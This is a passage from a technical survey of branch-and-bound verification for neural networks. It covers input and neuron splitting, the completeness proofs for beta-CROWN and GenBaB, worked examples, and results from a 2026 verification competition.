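The uniform condition also bounds the number of steps, which the limit theorem does not. Boyd, Ghosh and Magnani present the argument in their 2003 lecture notes, also called *Branch-and-Bound Methods*, for a best-first search that halves the longest side of one box at a time and stops when U_k − L_k ≤ ε.

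Suppose the starting box has d sides and volume V. Discarding boxes doesn't affect the count, so suppose the search keeps them all.

1. After k steps there are at least k boxes with total volume V, so one of them has volume at most V/k.
2. That box can't be long and thin. Let r be the ratio of the longest to the shortest side of the starting box, or 2 if that is larger. Halving the longest side never produces a box with a ratio above r. A box with longest side w therefore has volume at least (w/r)ᵈ.
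3. Together, these give a box with longest side w ≤ r(V/k)^(1/d), which is small once k is large. Its parent has a longest side of at most 2w.
4. If k is large enough, R2 makes the parent's gap at most ε. When the search split the parent, the parent had the smallest lower bound of all open boxes. So at that step U_j − L_j was already at most ε, and the search would have stopped.

For Lipschitz bounds on the unit cube, working through the constants gives at most about

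(2K√d/ε)ᵈ

steps. If the property holds with a minimum margin m, any ε below m is enough to prove it, because then L_k ≥ U_k − ε ≥ m − ε > 0. The argument doesn't need monotone bounds, since it looks only at the step when the search splits the small box's parent.

The step bound is a worst case, and a search often takes far fewer steps. With d = 5, K = 1 and m = 0.1, the bound is about 180 million steps. In a five-variable control theory problem from the lecture notes, which used tighter bounds than the Lipschitz bounds here, the search discarded nothing for about the first 100 steps. It had discarded 82% of the volume after 1,000 steps and found the minimum to within 0.001 after about 2,000.

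### How many boxes a margin requires

A simpler estimate comes from cutting the unit cube into equal cubes of side w until every one passes. The half-diagonal of such a cube is w√d/2. The value at its centre is at least m, so the Lipschitz bound certifies it when K√d·w/2 < m, or

w < 2m/(K√d).

This takes about (K√d/(2m))ᵈ cubes. With α-convexification, the shortfall is at most αdw²/4, so it is enough that

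w < 2√(m/(αd)),

which takes about (½√(αd/m))ᵈ cubes. The table gives the numbers for 5 inputs with K = α = 1, when the search can only halve sides.

| Margin m | Linear gap: halvings per side | Cubes | Quadratic gap: halvings per side | Cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 2 | 1,024 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| 0.001 | 11 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 6 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |

Making the margin ten times smaller multiplies the number of cubes required by 10⁵ with the linear gap and by about 316 with the quadratic gap, ignoring the rounding to whole halvings.

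With 784 inputs, as in an MNIST image, neither kind of bound makes a grid feasible. Halving every side once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Even shortening a cube's diagonal by a tenth, and with it the Lipschitz gap, requires halving 199 of the 784 sides. If every branch needs that improvement, the search produces about 8 × 10⁵⁹ boxes. With 5 inputs, the same improvement requires halving only 2 sides, which produces 4 boxes. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* cites this exponential growth in explaining why many verifiers now split neurons instead.

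### Convergence order and clustering

Splitting the input set into equal cubes uses more boxes than necessary, because the margin is usually well above its minimum on most of the set, and large boxes can be verified there. Small boxes are needed mainly near the minimisers, and their number depends on how fast the bounds tighten as boxes shrink and on the shape of g.

Kannan and Barton (2017), in *Convergence-Order Analysis of Branch-and-Bound Algorithms for Constrained Problems*, measure how fast bounds tighten by their *convergence order*. Lower bounds have order β if, for some constant τ,

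min g − L(S) ≤ τwᵝ

on every box S, where w is its longest side. Lipschitz bounds have order 1, with τ = K√d/2, and α-convexification has order 2. The order describes only what happens on small boxes. On large ones the constant τ matters more, so a second-order bound with a huge τ can be worse than a first-order one for as long as the search can afford to run.

For Lipschitz bounds, we can estimate the whole count. A box near z passes once its half-diagonal is below about g(z)/K, so a unit of volume there needs a number of boxes proportional to (K/g(z))ᵈ. Adding this up over the input set D gives a total proportional to

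∫_D dz / g(z)ᵈ = ∫_D dz / (g(z) − g* + m)ᵈ,

where g* = m is the minimum. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, prove a precise version for the problem of finding an optimum and certifying it to within ε. The number of evaluations is at most proportional to the same integral with ε in place of m, and a best-first search with Lipschitz bounds achieves this. They also prove that no method that knows only K and the values of g can do much better.

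The integral shows how the shape of g around its minimum affects the work.

| Shape of g at its minimum | Growth of the integral as m shrinks | Effect of a tenfold smaller m with 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| flat over a whole region | m⁻ᵈ | 100,000 times as many boxes |
| smooth valley, rising like r² at distance r | m^(−d/2) | about 316 times as many |
| sharp point or corner, rising like r | log(1/m) | a roughly constant number of extra boxes |

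A second-order bound such as α-convexification avoids the clustering at a smooth minimum, while a first-order bound is enough at a corner. Kannan and Barton similarly note that first-order convergence may be enough to avoid clustering when the minimum lies on a constraint. The function z − z² + 0.05 is an example, since it falls towards each end of [0, 1], where its slope has magnitude 1.

A constant function g is the hardest to certify, even though a single evaluation finds its minimum. Bachoc and colleagues point out that certifying the minimum takes about (K/ε)ᵈ evaluations, because a narrow dip could lie between any two points that the search has tried. This limit applies to methods that treat g as a black box. A verifier also has the network's weights, and a bound computed from them can prove, without any splitting, that a constant function has no dip.

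### What ReachLipBnB could handle

Entesari and colleagues tested the method on small systems. One was a robot arm, modelled by a network with 2 inputs and 50 hidden neurons. Another was a double integrator, which models a body whose acceleration the controller sets. It has 2 state variables, and its controller had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Enclosing its states over five time steps took 20 searches.

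The table gives the total number of branches and the average time over 100 runs. With refinement, the method divides each box into four and raises the box's lower bound to the smallest of the four new bounds if that is higher. The last two columns are for a controller trained to have a smaller Lipschitz constant.

| Tolerance ε | Branches | Time (s) | Branches, refined | Time (s) | Branches, smaller K | Time (s) |
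|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 0.99 | 500 | 1.06 | 200 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 4,300 | 1.20 | 2,300 | 1.57 | 1,500 | 1.06 |
| 0.001 | 8,800 | 1.52 | 5,200 | 2.38 | 2,900 | 1.23 |

Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 required only 8 times as many branches, whereas a grid in two dimensions would need 10,000 times as many boxes. Each tenfold reduction added a few thousand branches, which is roughly what the integral gives for a minimum at a corner. A corner minimum is plausible here because g is the sum of a linear function and a small network's output. The running time grew even less, so fixed work such as computing the Lipschitz constants probably took most of it.

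Two earlier methods took similar times on the same task. Reach-LP, which combines linear relaxations with input splitting, took 0.89 seconds, and Reach-SDP, which uses semidefinite programming, took 2.01 seconds.

The largest system was a quadrotor with 6 state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The method enclosed its states for 12 time steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, from a starting box whose sides were between 0.0002 and 0.1 long. Entesari and colleagues give no running time for this system.

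These enclosures remain sound despite the tolerance, because each face comes from a valid lower bound and can only lie too far out. But the next time step starts from the enlarged box, so the excess accumulates, which is known as the *wrapping effect*.

### Input splitting since 2025

Verifiers still split the input when it has few dimensions, but they use tighter bounds than a single Lipschitz constant gives. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) extends the verifier α,β-CROWN with a way to shrink boxes. For each box, α,β-CROWN computes a linear lower bound on g. The property holds wherever this bound is positive, so only the rest of the box needs more work.

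Suppose the linear function on the unit square is x + y − 0.5. It proves the property everywhere except in the triangle x + y ≤ 0.5, which fits inside a square of side 0.5. *Relaxed clipping* replaces the box with that smaller square, removing three quarters of the area without a split. *Complete clipping* also uses the inequality x + y ≤ 0.5 to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. Clipping is sound because it removes only inputs that the verifier has already certified. An exhaustive subdivision also remains exhaustive with clipping, since clipping can only make boxes smaller.

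Zhou and colleagues compared the verifier with and without complete clipping on three competition benchmarks. The times are totals for the properties each version proved.

| Benchmark | Boxes without clipping | Boxes with clipping | Time without (s) | Time with (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 7,154,387 | 1,533,068 | 281 | 169 |
| lsnc (stability of neural controllers) | 142,293,985 | 5,334,421 | 115 | 84 |
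| nn4sys (networks for computer systems) | 4,440,252 | 2,141,288 | 1,581 | 2,846 |

On lsnc, clipping reduced the number of boxes by 96% but the running time by only about a quarter, because each box took longer to process. On nn4sys, the extra processing took more time than clipping saved.

Harder control problems still need very large numbers of boxes. To prove that a neural controller stabilises a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, over a large range of starting states, α,β-CROWN with complete clipping took about 22 hours and processed 1.1 billion boxes. Without clipping, it did not finish within three days. The rate of about 14,000 boxes per second is possible because a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains.

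For reachability, the 2026 verifier CLIPPER splits the state at later time steps as well as at the start. *Closing the Loop* compares this with splitting only at the start, using 96 pieces in each case. Splitting at later steps too made the final set 1.4 times smaller in volume and took 25% longer for a model of a wheeled vehicle, and made it 1.7 times smaller and took 15% longer for a model of a rotating body. On the 12 problems of a 2025 competition for neural controllers, CLIPPER certified six of the eight true properties and computed reachable sets for all four false ones, including an aircraft model with 12 state variables, which took 14.6 seconds. The two true properties it failed to certify were for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking problem with only 4, so a small number of inputs doesn't by itself make a problem easy.

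## ReLU networks split neuron by neuron

An image has too many inputs to split one by one, so verifiers for image networks usually split neurons instead. With ReLU neurons this makes the search finite, because no branch needs to split the same neuron twice, whereas an input box can be halved forever. After the last split on a branch, the network is affine (a linear function plus a constant) on the remaining region. Whether the verifier is complete then depends on how it handles a region it can't split further.

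### Why the tree is finite

A ReLU is *undecided* on a region if the known bounds on its input allow both signs. Only undecided ReLUs need to be split, and splitting one fixes the sign of its input in each branch.

Suppose the search has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input along one branch. Each neuron in the first hidden layer receives an affine function of the network input z and outputs either that function or zero. The second layer therefore also receives affine functions of z, and so does every later layer. The constraints collected along the branch are then linear inequalities in z. The branch ends in a *leaf* of the tree, the part of the input box that satisfies these inequalities, and the margin g is affine on it.

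If n neurons are undecided at the start, no branch contains more than n splits, so the tree has at most 2ⁿ leaves and the search ends regardless of the order in which it explores the regions. The argument extends to the piecewise linear networks that Bunel and colleagues consider, which also include max-pooling units, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

Consistency requires that the search can split every open region and that the gap closes along every infinite chain. A finite tree has no infinite chain, so even very loose bounds satisfy the second requirement. The first can fail at a leaf, where no undecided neuron is left to split. If the leaf's lower bound is zero or negative and the verifier has found no counterexample, the leaf stays open and the search cannot continue.

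Linear programming avoids this. Minimising an affine function subject to linear inequalities has three possible outcomes:

- The constraints contradict each other, so the leaf contains no inputs and the search discards it.
- The minimum is positive, so the search discards the leaf.
- The minimum is zero or negative. The input that attains it is a counterexample, because the network equals the affine function there.

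In exact arithmetic, a search that solves this programme at every open leaf always reaches an answer. This is true even when the property's minimum is exactly zero, a case where a box-splitting search can run forever. For example, the function ReLU(z − 1/3) + ReLU(1/3 − z) on [0, 1] is zero only at z = 1/3, a point that repeated halving never reaches. After a split on the sign of z − 1/3, the linear programme on either side returns z = 1/3.

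### A search that gets stuck

Solving a linear programme for every region is slow, so most current verifiers use *linear bound propagation*, which encloses each undecided ReLU between two lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation, and the lower line is αx̂, where x̂ is the neuron's input and the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The method substitutes these lines layer by layer, working backwards from the output, to get a linear lower bound on g in terms of the network's inputs. The minimum of a linear function over a box has a simple formula, which a GPU can evaluate for many regions at once.

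However, the formula takes the minimum over the whole input box, including inputs that violate the region's neuron constraints. A network with one input x in [−1, 1] and three hidden neurons shows the effect:

g(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(−x − 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.8.

The neurons, in order, are A, B and C. The minimum of g is 0.3, reached at every x from 0.5 to 1, so the property g > 0 holds. Bound propagation with lower slopes of 0 for A and B and the upper line (x + 1)/2 for C gives g ≥ 0.3 − x/2. This bound is −0.2 at x = 1, which is too low to prove the property, so the search has to split.

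Suppose it splits A, then B, then C. None of the bounds along the way is positive, so it reaches all eight leaves. In the table, "on" means that the neuron's input is at least zero, and "off" means that it is at most zero.

| A, B, C | Inputs in the leaf | Formula for g | Bound over [−1, 1] | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | [−0.5, 0] | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| off, off, on | [0, 0.5] | 0.8 − x | −0.2 | 0.3 |
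| off, on, off | [−1, −0.5] | 0.3 − x | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| off, on, on | none | 0.3 − 2x | −1.7 | none |
| on, off, off | none | 0.3 + x | −0.7 | none |
| on, off, on | [0.5, 1] | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| on, on, off | none | −0.2 | −0.2 | none |
| on, on, on | none | −0.2 − x | −1.2 | none |

The search certifies two leaves but cannot certify the other six. Four of those six contain no inputs. The other two contain inputs, and g is positive on them, but the bound comes from x = 1, which lies outside both.

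A slope of 0.5 for A would have avoided the problem here, because it gives a bound of 0.05 on the whole interval and proves the property without a split. But a leaf has no undecided neurons, so it has no slopes to adjust. Ignoring the constraints also makes the bounds non-monotone. Switching A off forces its slope to 0, and the bound falls from 0.05 to −0.2 even though the region is smaller.

### Incompleteness and its repair

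*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that branch-and-bound with linear bound propagation alone is incomplete, even if it splits every neuron. Its counterexample is the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], whose output is always zero, and the property to verify is that the output is at least zero. No input makes one neuron negative and the other positive, but bound propagation doesn't account for this and computes a lower bound of −1 in both regions where the neurons have opposite signs.

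They also offered a proof that the search becomes complete if linear programming detects every leaf that contains no inputs. The proof assumes that bound propagation finds the exact minimum on all other leaves, because the network is linear there. The leaf (off, off, on) above is a counterexample to this step. It contains inputs and g is affine on it, but the bound is −0.2 and the true minimum is 0.3. The linear programme must therefore minimise g as well as check whether leaves are empty.

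The published algorithm does this, so the error affects the theorem rather than the verifier. To save time, it calls the linear programming solver only when bound propagation stops making progress or the number of open regions exceeds a limit, which was 12,000 in the experiments. When the solver eliminates a region, the algorithm tries to eliminate its parent next, because that would also remove all the parent's descendants.

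Xu and colleagues tested the verifier on CIFAR-10 image classifiers. On the easiest properties of a network with 3,172 ReLUs, it needed 2,589 branches on average, while an earlier verifier that solved a linear programme for every region needed 585. But the newer verifier took 11.9 seconds instead of 522, so it was about 200 times faster per branch.

The verifier's speed depended on optimising the lower slopes by gradient steps. Without this, it took 587 seconds. Optimised slopes can give a better bound than the linear programme because the programme's triangle relaxations use fixed bounds for the hidden neurons. By contrast, optimising the slopes in early layers tightens the bounds on later neurons, and therefore their relaxations.

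### Multipliers for the neuron constraints

Bound propagation can also take the neuron constraints into account without a linear programming solver. Every input in the leaf (off, off, on) satisfies x − 0.5 ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the product β(x − 0.5) is therefore at most zero there, and

g(x) ≥ 0.8 − x + β(x − 0.5).

With β = 1, the x terms cancel, leaving 0.3 for every x in [−1, 1]. This is the exact minimum on the leaf. β is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which sets the penalty for violating the constraint. It need not be optimal, since any β strictly between 0.4 and 1.2 gives a positive bound.

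The same method eliminates empty leaves. In the leaf (on, on, on), neuron B requires x ≤ −0.5. Adding x + 0.5 to the formula −0.2 − x gives 0.3, so the search can discard the leaf. The leaf (on, on, off) needs two constraints together, because its formula is the constant −0.2 and any single multiplier would only lower the bound. Neuron A requires x ≥ 0.5, which contradicts the constraint from B. With the same multiplier γ on both, the added terms are

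γ(0.5 − x) + γ(x + 0.5) = γ.

The bound is therefore −0.2 + γ. Because γ can be as large as we like, the bound can grow without limit, which proves that the leaf is empty.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds these multipliers into linear bound propagation. When the backward pass reaches a layer, it adds one term for each neuron split there. The term is −β times the neuron's input if the split constrains that input to be at least zero, and +β times the input if the split constrains it to be at most zero. The pass then carries these terms back to the network's inputs with the rest of the bound. This also works in deep layers, where a neuron's input may still depend on undecided ReLUs. If all multipliers are zero, the result is the ordinary bound.

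The method, called β-CROWN, improves the multipliers and slopes by gradient ascent. Every choice with β ≥ 0 and slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier stays sound even if the ascent stops early. Wang and colleagues prove that the best choice gives the same bound as the linear programme with split constraints if both use the same bounds for the hidden neurons. At a leaf, that bound is the exact minimum of g, or it grows without limit if the leaf is empty. They conclude from this that branch-and-bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete.

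Completeness, unlike soundness, requires enough ascent steps. In the leaf (off, off, on), the bound starts at −0.2 and rises by half of any increase in β. With a step length of 0.1, each gradient step raises β by 0.05, so the bound first becomes positive at the ninth step. A verifier that stopped after five steps would leave the leaf open and would then have to continue the ascent or solve the linear programme. If a leaf's minimum is exactly zero, a bound is not enough, and the verifier must also find the input that attains the minimum.

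On a CIFAR-10 network with 3,756 ReLUs, β-CROWN averaged 205 branches and 6.1 seconds per property. The verifier from *Fast and Complete*, which used the same kind of rule for choosing neurons, averaged 2,455 branches and 106 seconds. Wang and colleagues took the second set of results from the original authors instead of rerunning the verifier, so the branch counts are a safer comparison than the times.

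### Tighter bounds and fewer splits

With a tighter bound, the search can leave more neurons unsplit, and each of them can save an entire subtree.

In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) compute bounds from the triangle relaxation without a general-purpose solver. Lagrangian decomposition makes two copies of the inputs to each hidden layer, one for the calculation before that layer and one for the calculation after it. The method then drops the requirement that the copies agree and penalises any difference between them. This breaks the problem into small pieces that link neighbouring layers and are easy to minimise separately.

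Any set of Lagrange multipliers on the links between layers gives a valid lower bound, and adjusting them raises the bound towards the optimum of the relaxation. A GPU can solve several hundred of these problems at once. β-CROWN uses multipliers in the same way, but applies them to the split constraints.

De Palma and colleagues also changed how the search chooses which neuron to split. A quick score first selects a few candidates, then the verifier computes bounds for each candidate split and keeps the one that improves them most. Their verifier, BaDNB, reduced average verification times by factors of up to 50. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it needed about 38,000 branches per property on the network with 3,172 ReLUs, while an earlier verifier with the same kind of bounds but a simpler rule for choosing neurons needed about 195,000.

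All these methods relax each neuron separately, so for given bounds on the hidden neurons they can't do better than the triangles. This limit is known as the *convex relaxation barrier*. In the three-neuron example, the best bound from triangles on the whole interval is 0.05, well below the true minimum of 0.3. The triangles allow A to be small while C is large, although both depend on the same x. In fact,

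ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5

for every x. Adding this one inequality to the relaxation gives g ≥ 0 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, the exact minimum, without a split.

A *multi-neuron relaxation* consists of such inequalities for groups of neurons. Finding them for every group takes a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) does so only for a small selection of neurons. It selects them using scores that other verifiers use to decide where to split, because those scores identify the neurons whose relaxation loosens the bound most. On fully connected networks trained on MNIST, adding this method to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more problems than the basic version and reduced the running time by 17%.

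Tight relaxations don't replace splitting. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with PRIMA, which uses a multi-neuron relaxation but doesn't split, on four fully connected MNIST networks. PRIMA proved robustness for 42.8% to 69.0% of images, depending on the network, and took 159 to 395 seconds on average. β-CROWN proved it for 62.0% to 77.4% and took 86 to 103 seconds. Current verifiers combine the two approaches. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN adds *cutting planes*, extra linear inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of values, as it splits.

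### The worst case

Even with better bounds, the worst-case tree size is exponential in the number of undecided neurons. If all 3,172 ReLUs of the CIFAR-10 network were undecided, the full tree would have 2³¹⁷² leaves, or about 10⁹⁵⁵.

Most of those leaves may contain no inputs. In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and d inputs, each neuron changes sign along a flat surface in the input space. These surfaces divide the space into at most

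C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. The three-neuron example has one input, so at most 1 + 3 = 4 of its eight leaves can contain an interval of inputs, and four do. With 50 neurons and 5 inputs, at most about 2.4 million of the 10¹⁵ sign patterns are possible in this sense. A verifier that recognises contradictory signs early can therefore avoid most of the tree.

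NeuralSAT, another verifier in the 2026 competition, uses *conflict-driven clause learning* for this purpose. When it finds a combination of neuron signs that can't occur, it records the combination and avoids it in other branches.

Even so, the problem is NP-complete. We can see why by translating a logical formula into a network. Let each input xᵢ range over [0, 1], where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The expression

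xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)

is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so it penalises any value that is neither true nor false. Now take a clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", which is false only when x₂ is true and the other two variables are false. The expression ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) is 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of truth values.

Let g be the sum of these expressions over all variables and all clauses. Then g is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the assignments that make every clause true. The property g > 0 therefore holds exactly when no such assignment exists. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also quickly solve *3-SAT*, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of three-variable clauses can be satisfied.

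The 2026 competition included a benchmark of this kind, called SAT ReLU. It contains 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 2 to 100 variables each, encoded as networks with one hidden layer. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and two other tools answered all 100 correctly, with a limit of about 100 seconds per formula. Verifiers can therefore solve some problems of this size despite the general problem's NP-completeness, including unsatisfiable formulas, where they must rule out every assignment.

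### Results in the 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN settled 93.8% of the problems in the main track, but its success varied widely between benchmarks. The table gives its results on eight sets of piecewise linear networks. The time limits are averages over the problems in each set.

| Benchmark | Network | Time limit (s) | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs | 116 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
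| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 128 ReLUs | 20 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU | one hidden layer | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million parameters | 1,200 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | 100 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CORA (small images) | 7 layers of 250 ReLUs | 30 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Challenging Certified Training | convolutional | 360 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

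The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow changes to only one pixel, which probably leaves few neurons undecided. The CORA networks are far smaller, but α,β-CROWN did not resolve 28 of their 180 properties, although it had a much shorter time limit.

The results also depend on how the organisers and contributors selected the problems. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that plain bound propagation could verify. The Challenging Certified Training set is harder still. It uses networks trained to be easy to certify, and Konstantin Kaulen chose 60 properties according to how long α,β-CROWN had needed for them. It had failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 18 of the 60. Across the full 60,000 properties from which Kaulen drew the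 sample, it had timed out on 5%. For one of the six networks, the timeout rate was 14%.

α,β-CROWN didn't settle 209 problems in the main track. The last four benchmarks in the table account for 113 of them, and another 77 involve vision transformers, which use smooth operations as well as piecewise linear ones.

Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, tests the effect of undecided neurons directly. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more of them. For example, a neuron with an always positive input s simply outputs s, which is equal to

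ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) + t

for any number t. If t lies within the range of s, this replaces one decided neuron by two undecided ones. Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 problems in this set, 96 of them by proof. SuperSimple, which doesn't split, proved only 28.

Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, came second overall, and did slightly better than α,β-CROWN on TinyImageNet. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Like α,β-CROWN, it combines optimised slopes with branch-and-bound on a GPU, and it also uses an integer programming solver.

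The proofs of soundness and completeness apply to the algorithms, so a program that implements them can still contain errors. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 86 of them on safeNLP, and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts include cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample, so we can't tell from them how many false properties the tools certified. The incorrect result for α,β-CROWN was on SoundnessBench, a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples that gradient-based searches tend to miss.

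## Networks with smooth or discontinuous activations

A ReLU needs only one split, because it is linear on each side of zero. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) has no linear piece. If its input ranges over an interval of width w, the straight line between the two ends of the curve can differ from the curve by up to about 0.012w². Halving the interval divides this maximum error by four, but no finite number of halvings brings it to zero. A search can therefore split the same neuron forever, and the bounds are consistent only if the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrinks to zero along every infinite sequence of nested splits.

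### GenBaB

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Zhouxing Shi, Qirui Jin and colleagues, 2024; published 2025) extends the neuron-splitting search of α,β-CROWN to almost any nonlinear operation. The extension, GenBaB, also handles operations with several inputs, such as the multiplications in LSTMs (networks that read a sequence step by step) and vision transformers (networks that compare patches of an image with one another).

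GenBaB encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and substitutes these backwards from the output, as for ReLUs. Take a product xy with x in [x₁, x₂] and y in [y₁, y₂]. Since (x − x₁)(y − y₁) and (x₂ − x)(y₂ − y) can't be negative,

xy ≥ y₁x + x₁y − x₁y₁ and xy ≥ y₂x + x₂y − x₂y₂.

Any weighted average of the two right-hand sides is also a valid lower bound, so the verifier can adjust the weight to tighten the final result. For a sine, GenBaB uses the line through the curve's endpoints if that line stays on one side of the curve. Otherwise it uses a tangent and adjusts the point of contact.

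To split a neuron whose input lies in [l, u], GenBaB picks a point p and creates one region for [l, p] and one for [p, u]. Lagrange multipliers enforce the new constraint, as in β-CROWN. To save time, GenBaB updates only the interval of the neuron it just split.

The midpoint is often a poor choice for p. On [0, 4], for example, tanh bends sharply near 0 and is almost flat beyond 2. If each piece has the chord as its lower line and the tangent at its midpoint as its upper line, cutting at 2 leaves a total area of 0.59 between the lines, while cutting at 1.3 leaves 0.34. GenBaB precomputes the points that minimise this area for a grid of possible intervals and stores them in a table. Building the table took between 49 seconds and 13 minutes per model, and each model's table is reused for every image.

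To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each possible split would raise the lower bound. Computing the new bound exactly would require a pass through the network for every candidate, so GenBaB uses an approximate score called BBPS. It recomputes only the relaxations of the operations that the candidate neuron feeds directly, and reuses stored linear bounds from there to the output. It then substitutes linear bounds on the neuron, stored during the first verification attempt, to express the result directly in terms of the network's inputs. An older score, BaBSR, goes back only as far as the layer before the neuron and drops the remaining linear terms.

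### What GenBaB could verify

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 1/255. They removed images that bound propagation alone could verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept at most 100 of the rest for each network. Each search had a time limit of 300 seconds. The table gives the number of images verified. The basic search cuts at midpoints and uses a generalised BaBSR score. GeLU is a smooth activation similar to ReLU.

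| Network | No splitting | Basic search | With BBPS | With BBPS and table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| sine, 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GeLU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GeLU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

The choice of which neuron to branch on mattered most for the sine networks. The table of branching points helped most on the smaller GeLU network. On the larger one, it only offset the loss from using BBPS instead of the older score.

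On four vision transformers, GenBaB verified 49 to 72 images, compared with 1 to 11 without splitting. Most of this gain came from the networks' ReLUs, since splitting only the ReLUs verified 47 to 70 images. Splitting the smooth operations as well added one or two images per network. The effect was similarly small on a benchmark that checks a neural network's plans for running electric power plants. An attack refuted one of the benchmark's 23 properties. GenBaB proved the other 22, while the same search restricted to ReLUs proved 21 and bound propagation without splitting proved 16.

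On six of eight older sigmoid and tanh networks for MNIST, GenBaB verified more images than any other valid result. Splitting brought no improvement on the other two. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds there were too loose, perhaps because these networks had not been trained for robustness. The comparison also showed that an earlier paper's result with the verifier Marabou was impossible, since it reported 96 of 100 images verified on a network where at most 92 can be robust.

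### Bounds that converge on regions that don't shrink

Shi and colleagues state no convergence theorem for GenBaB, so the analysis here is not from their paper. The usual proof of consistency doesn't apply because a neuron split need not shrink the region of inputs to a point, though consistency itself doesn't require this.

Let two inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], write s = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and take

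g = s² − s³ + 0.05.

The verifier treats the square and the cube as two separate operations on s. The minimum of g is 0.05, at s = 0 and s = 1. If a region requires 0 ≤ s ≤ w, then s³ is at most w²s there. Since (s − w²/2)² is never negative, s² is at least w²s − w⁴/4. Together these give

g ≥ 0.05 − w⁴/4.

The bound is −0.2 for w = 1 and 0.034 for w = 1/2. Splitting at s = 0 and s = 1/2 proves the property, because the other two pieces also have positive bounds.

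A search for the exact minimum would continue with w = 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the shortfall w⁴/4 would go to zero. In the input square, each of these regions is a strip around the line x₂ = −x₁. The strips become thinner, but each contains the whole diagonal from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). The gap therefore closes even though the subdivision is not exhaustive.

The same holds for any network of continuous operations if three things are true along every endless chain:

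1. The input interval of every relaxed operation shrinks to a point.
2. The relaxations become exact as their intervals shrink.
3. The lower bound is the minimum of the relaxed problem with all split constraints enforced.

To see why, let x* be the network input at which the relaxed problem attains its minimum L(S). The real network's hidden values at x* differ slightly from the relaxed ones. For the first operations, the difference comes only from their own relaxation error, while later operations also inherit the effects of earlier errors. These differences all go to zero, so g(x*) − L(S) does too. If the search evaluates g at x*, the global upper bound is at most g(x*), and the bounds are consistent.

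The first requirement is slightly stronger than necessary. The relaxation error of a product is at most the product of the widths of the two factors' intervals, so it goes to zero if either width goes to zero and the other stays bounded.

### A neuron that the search stops splitting

GenBaB's branching points are compatible with the first requirement. The table covers inputs from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.01, so it contains about 1,000 possible cuts for an operation with one input. Once the search cuts a neuron's interval at one of these points, the point is an endpoint of both pieces, so cutting there again on that branch is useless. When the table offers no valid point, GenBaB cuts in the middle. Therefore, if the search splits a neuron infinitely often, all but finitely many of the cuts are at midpoints, and the interval shrinks to zero width.

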